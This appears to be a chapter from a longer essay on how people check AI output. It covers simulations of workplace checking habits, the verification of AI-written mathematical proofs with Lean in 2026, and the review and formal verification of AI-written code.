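Making checks easier does little because of the values Biswas chose. On these hard tasks, the burden of a check averages about 0.15, and the remedy reduces it to about 0.04. But when almost everyone else skips checks, social pressure adds nearly 0.3 to that burden. Visible checking works in the opposite direction, because each colleague seen checking makes checking more attractive, so more agents check and are seen in turn.

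The 100% in the last row depends on Biswas giving visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of visible unchecked use. At lower strengths, Biswas found only a partial recovery. The model also assumes that people copy what they see their colleagues do, so it cannot be evidence that they do. No field data support it, and Biswas presents its results as hypotheses to test. An employer could test the main one fairly easily by showing some teams how often their colleagues check AI answers and comparing those teams with others.

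In Biswas's simulations, agents who started out trusting the AI a great deal ended up checking it as much as agents who started out trusting it little. In the model, high initial expectations, such as hype might create, wear off with experience, while the influence of colleagues lasts. But the agents learn something about the AI's quality even when they don't check. People whose errors stay hidden may learn nothing, so their first impression could last much longer.

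### From volunteers to institutions

These experiments mostly concern what one person does with one answer. A hospital's decision about whether to test a sepsis model on its own records is different because it involves several people, testing needs staff and money, and a test may delay a launch that managers have already announced. An institution can also pass some of the cost of its errors on to others, as the Post Office did when it made subpostmasters pay for false shortfalls, while volunteers who lose 10 cents for a wrong answer cannot.

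Laboratory experiments are a better model of how staff use a system than of how managers buy one. A volunteer may assume that the researchers have supplied a tool that works, much as a nurse may assume that the hospital tested its alarm before switching it on. Experience does not remove the problem, since even very experienced radiologists often gave the wrong rating when an AI suggested it. These experiments do not show how a purchasing committee would react to a vendor's claims.

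Marai and colleagues, who build visualisation and AI tools for medicine and biology, describe some cases from their own work. Several organisations wanted to use a tool for analysing microscope images months before its validation was finished. Clinicians using another system accepted predictions that its developers knew were wrong. One of the research groups had itself adopted a program for identifying cells without looking into its validation, because they needed it and it seemed to work reasonably well. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that people adopt tools early because the tools are useful and appear to work, which is a simpler explanation than hype.

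Separating the effect of hype from the effect of cost would take an experiment with the people who buy these systems. Researchers could give hospital purchasing staff the same technical file on a prediction model, add enthusiastic press coverage to half the copies, and record who asks for a local trial before signing. They could also vary the cost of the trial to see whether press coverage or cost deters more people from testing.

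## How AI-written proofs and code were checked in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts online, nearly all produced by an AI model it had not released. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that one result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Expectations of AI in mathematics were very high, and AI largely met them. Mathematicians could also test much of its work with a program that checks every step of a proof, whereas hospitals had no similar way to check Watson's advice.

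### The October release

The manuscripts contain solutions or partial progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, about one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of OpenAI's results came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Riemann zeta function result that Kontorovich praised was an exception to the procedure, and people edited that paper to make it more readable.

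About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI-written mathematical works came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In November the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, put the share of papers with such proofs at about 45%. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for each result. In October it called the 700 manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

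OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. The withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs, the commentator Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the Lean-checked results first.

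OpenAI did not publish the list of problems the model had failed to solve, though Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought it should. Without that list, outsiders can't judge how capable the model is. But leaving out failures is less harmful here than in medicine, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. If a company tested 4,000 drugs and published only the 372 that seemed to work, many of the successes could be flukes.

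### What Lean checks

In Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd.

1. The definition: a whole number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* (zero or more) such that *n* = 2*k* + 1.
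2. The theorem: if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.
3. The proof: *n* × *n* = (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. This has the form that the definition requires, with 2*k*² + 2*k* in place of *k*.

If the writer drops a term or gets a sign wrong, the two sides of the equation no longer match and Lean rejects the proof, regardless of the writer's reputation.

If someone mistypes the definition of an odd number as *n* = 2*k* + 2, Lean will still accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", because (2*k* + 2)² = 2(2*k*² + 4*k* + 1) + 2. The theorem is true, but it is about positive even numbers. Someone who knows what "odd" is supposed to mean has to read the definition to notice the mistake.

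Lean, like any software, can have faults. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits exploited one to produce a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers fixed the more serious part of the fault about three hours after the report, and the rest within five days. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, so anyone following the recommended checks would have had a warning.

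### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Fermat's Last Theorem shows machine checking of proofs at its best. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of it in eleven days in 2026, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof runs to 13 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but a mathematician needs to check only that one line because Lean's kernel checks the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who held a five-year grant to produce such a proof, compiled Anthropic's code himself (The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

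In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI auditors then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Seven other theorems were false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. People therefore make such errors both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical writing. Another collection, of 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections of this kind.

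Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. This is a small worry for the zeta-function result, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined selected results and judged several statements faithful, but only four of the nine manuscripts in one group originally had Lean code, and that code covered only supporting lemmas. A label saying that a result "has a Lean proof" can therefore mean that Lean checked the whole result or only some supporting lemmas.

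The written paper may also give a different argument from the Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked for the argument in Lean, the chatbot supplied a correct proof using the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the original argument was still wrong.

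They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper bounds a quantity by assuming control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean code needs five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

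A press release can also overstate what even a flawless proof establishes, and most readers will see only the press release. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, exists. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, read the Lean code after its release in November and objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it established only a weak form of existence. The official description of the million-dollar prize problem excludes that form unless the solver also proves further properties.

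### A counterexample and a long proof

Some discoveries hardly need a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a point's coordinates into new ones using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

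In 2026 a counterexample from Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. To check it, a reader first multiplies out the determinant and confirms that everything except a constant cancels. The reader then puts in two different points and confirms that the map sends them to the same place, which means nothing can undo the map. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify, though a brute-force search would very probably not have found it. Because such a result can be checked directly, it doesn't matter how often the model is wrong.

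Some counterexamples are harder to check. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture concerned how this number grows as points are added, so refuting it took a mathematical argument rather than a single arrangement of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. Counterexamples of all kinds made up only 21% of the October results.

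Long proofs in ordinary prose are the hardest to check. A reader has to follow every step, and a specialist who finds the strategy convincing can still miss a wrong sign on page 40. More than half the October results had only this kind of proof at first.

### Who read the rest

Specialists began with the problems they knew. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard went through 30 number theory manuscripts and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a Lean proof. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes Roman Sauer, who recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and wrote that he was "stunned". These reactions came within days, so they show more about what experts found plausible and impressive than about what they had checked.

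Many of the papers were hard to read. A mathematician told Melissa Lee of Monash University that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected a paper on one of his favourite problems because he could not understand it (ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). The Lean code is not much help to such a reader. Intermediate claims usually help people follow an argument, but many of those in the code were unnecessary. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library.

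AI can also check proofs written in prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived, so faulty arguments were common in this small group but false theorems were not. The findings also suggest that the number of manuscripts OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first day, 17, was a poor guide to how many contained mistakes.

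An AI referee that finds no errors gives much weaker assurance than Lean does. Twelve rounds of checks with leading models found no error in an early draft about another problem, the Manin constant conjecture, but OSVerify then found one. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would be 1 in 4,096. More likely, the models tended to miss the same error, so running them again added little.

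### Code that AI writes

Software companies seldom have an exact statement of what a program should do. They rely mainly on tests, which run the program on particular inputs, and on code review, in which a colleague reads a change before the company accepts it.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 45 times as much at the same speed would take more than 22 hours a day. People must be reading much of the code quickly or not at all, which leaves more of the checking to tests and other AI programs.

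Software need not get worse, because tests take little effort to run and AI can write many more of them. But an AI that has misunderstood the task may write the same misunderstanding into the tests, and the program will then pass them.

There are few good measurements of review effort, and they soon go out of date. In early 2025, the research group METR recorded 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks. When using the AI tools of that time, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. They took 19% longer than without AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown can't be used to estimate their effect on speed now. The developers' mistaken belief is more interesting because they were experts judging their own work.

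FrontierCode 2.0, a newer test from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The score suggests that reviewers still have plenty to reject, but because the tasks are deliberately hard, it does not mean that half of Claude's everyday code is bad. Neither study counts the faults that reach users. To show whether review is keeping up, a company would have to publish its rate of serious faults before and after AI began writing most of its code.

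### Proofs about software

A proof can cover every input, which no set of tests can do. Such proofs used to take enormous effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. They described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

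The guarantees are narrow. One is that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and inputs up to a set size. This is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors to break into computers, but a program without them can still calculate the wrong answer. Horizon's Dalmellington fault, which recorded one £8,000 transfer four times, could have happened without a memory error. A proof would have ruled it out only if somebody had thought to require that Horizon record each transfer just once.

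De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. "Correct" here means that the program meets its specification. A natural requirement for a compression program is that unpacking a packed file returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it. The proof covers only the new Lean version, not the older C code that most computers run.

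### Why errors came to light quickly

In mathematics, high expectations did not stop people from checking. Once someone has written a proof in Lean, checking it takes little effort and catches nearly every logical error. AI has also made the Lean code much easier to write. In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

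Checkers also don't need access to the machine that produced a proof. OpenAI kept its model private and most of its prompts secret, but anyone could download the manuscripts and look for mistakes. Subpostmasters could not make a similar check because Fujitsu held the records they needed. Outside checking does depend on publication, however. OpenAI at first left its 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof with a committee of five physicists, so outsiders could not assess it. Woit reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI to work out their own explanations.

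Many people also stood to gain from finding a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same famous problems, and an academic who finds an error in a celebrated proof earns credit. Zvi took the small number of known errors as a good sign, since so many mathematicians would love to find one. That argument is stronger for famous results than for obscure ones, which may have had no careful reader.

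Hostility toward OpenAI may explain some of the scrutiny. More than 8,000 mathematicians had already signed a statement protesting the company's handling of the Navier–Stokes result. They might have scrutinized the same proofs less, even with the same tools, if the proofs had come from a company they liked better. We therefore can't tell from mathematics in 2026 how much checking the tools alone would have produced.

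### Too many papers for the readers

Even when a proof's logic is easy to check, people are still needed to judge whether the result is new, interesting or properly explained. On 1 October 2026, five days before OpenAI's release, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Moderators screen papers but do not referee them, so even the lightest stage of human review was under strain.

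Under arXiv's limit of two papers a month, one submitter would need about 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. OpenAI put them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where no moderator had to look at them first. The limit did not reduce total submissions to arXiv, at least at first. Times Higher Education reported that they rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time.
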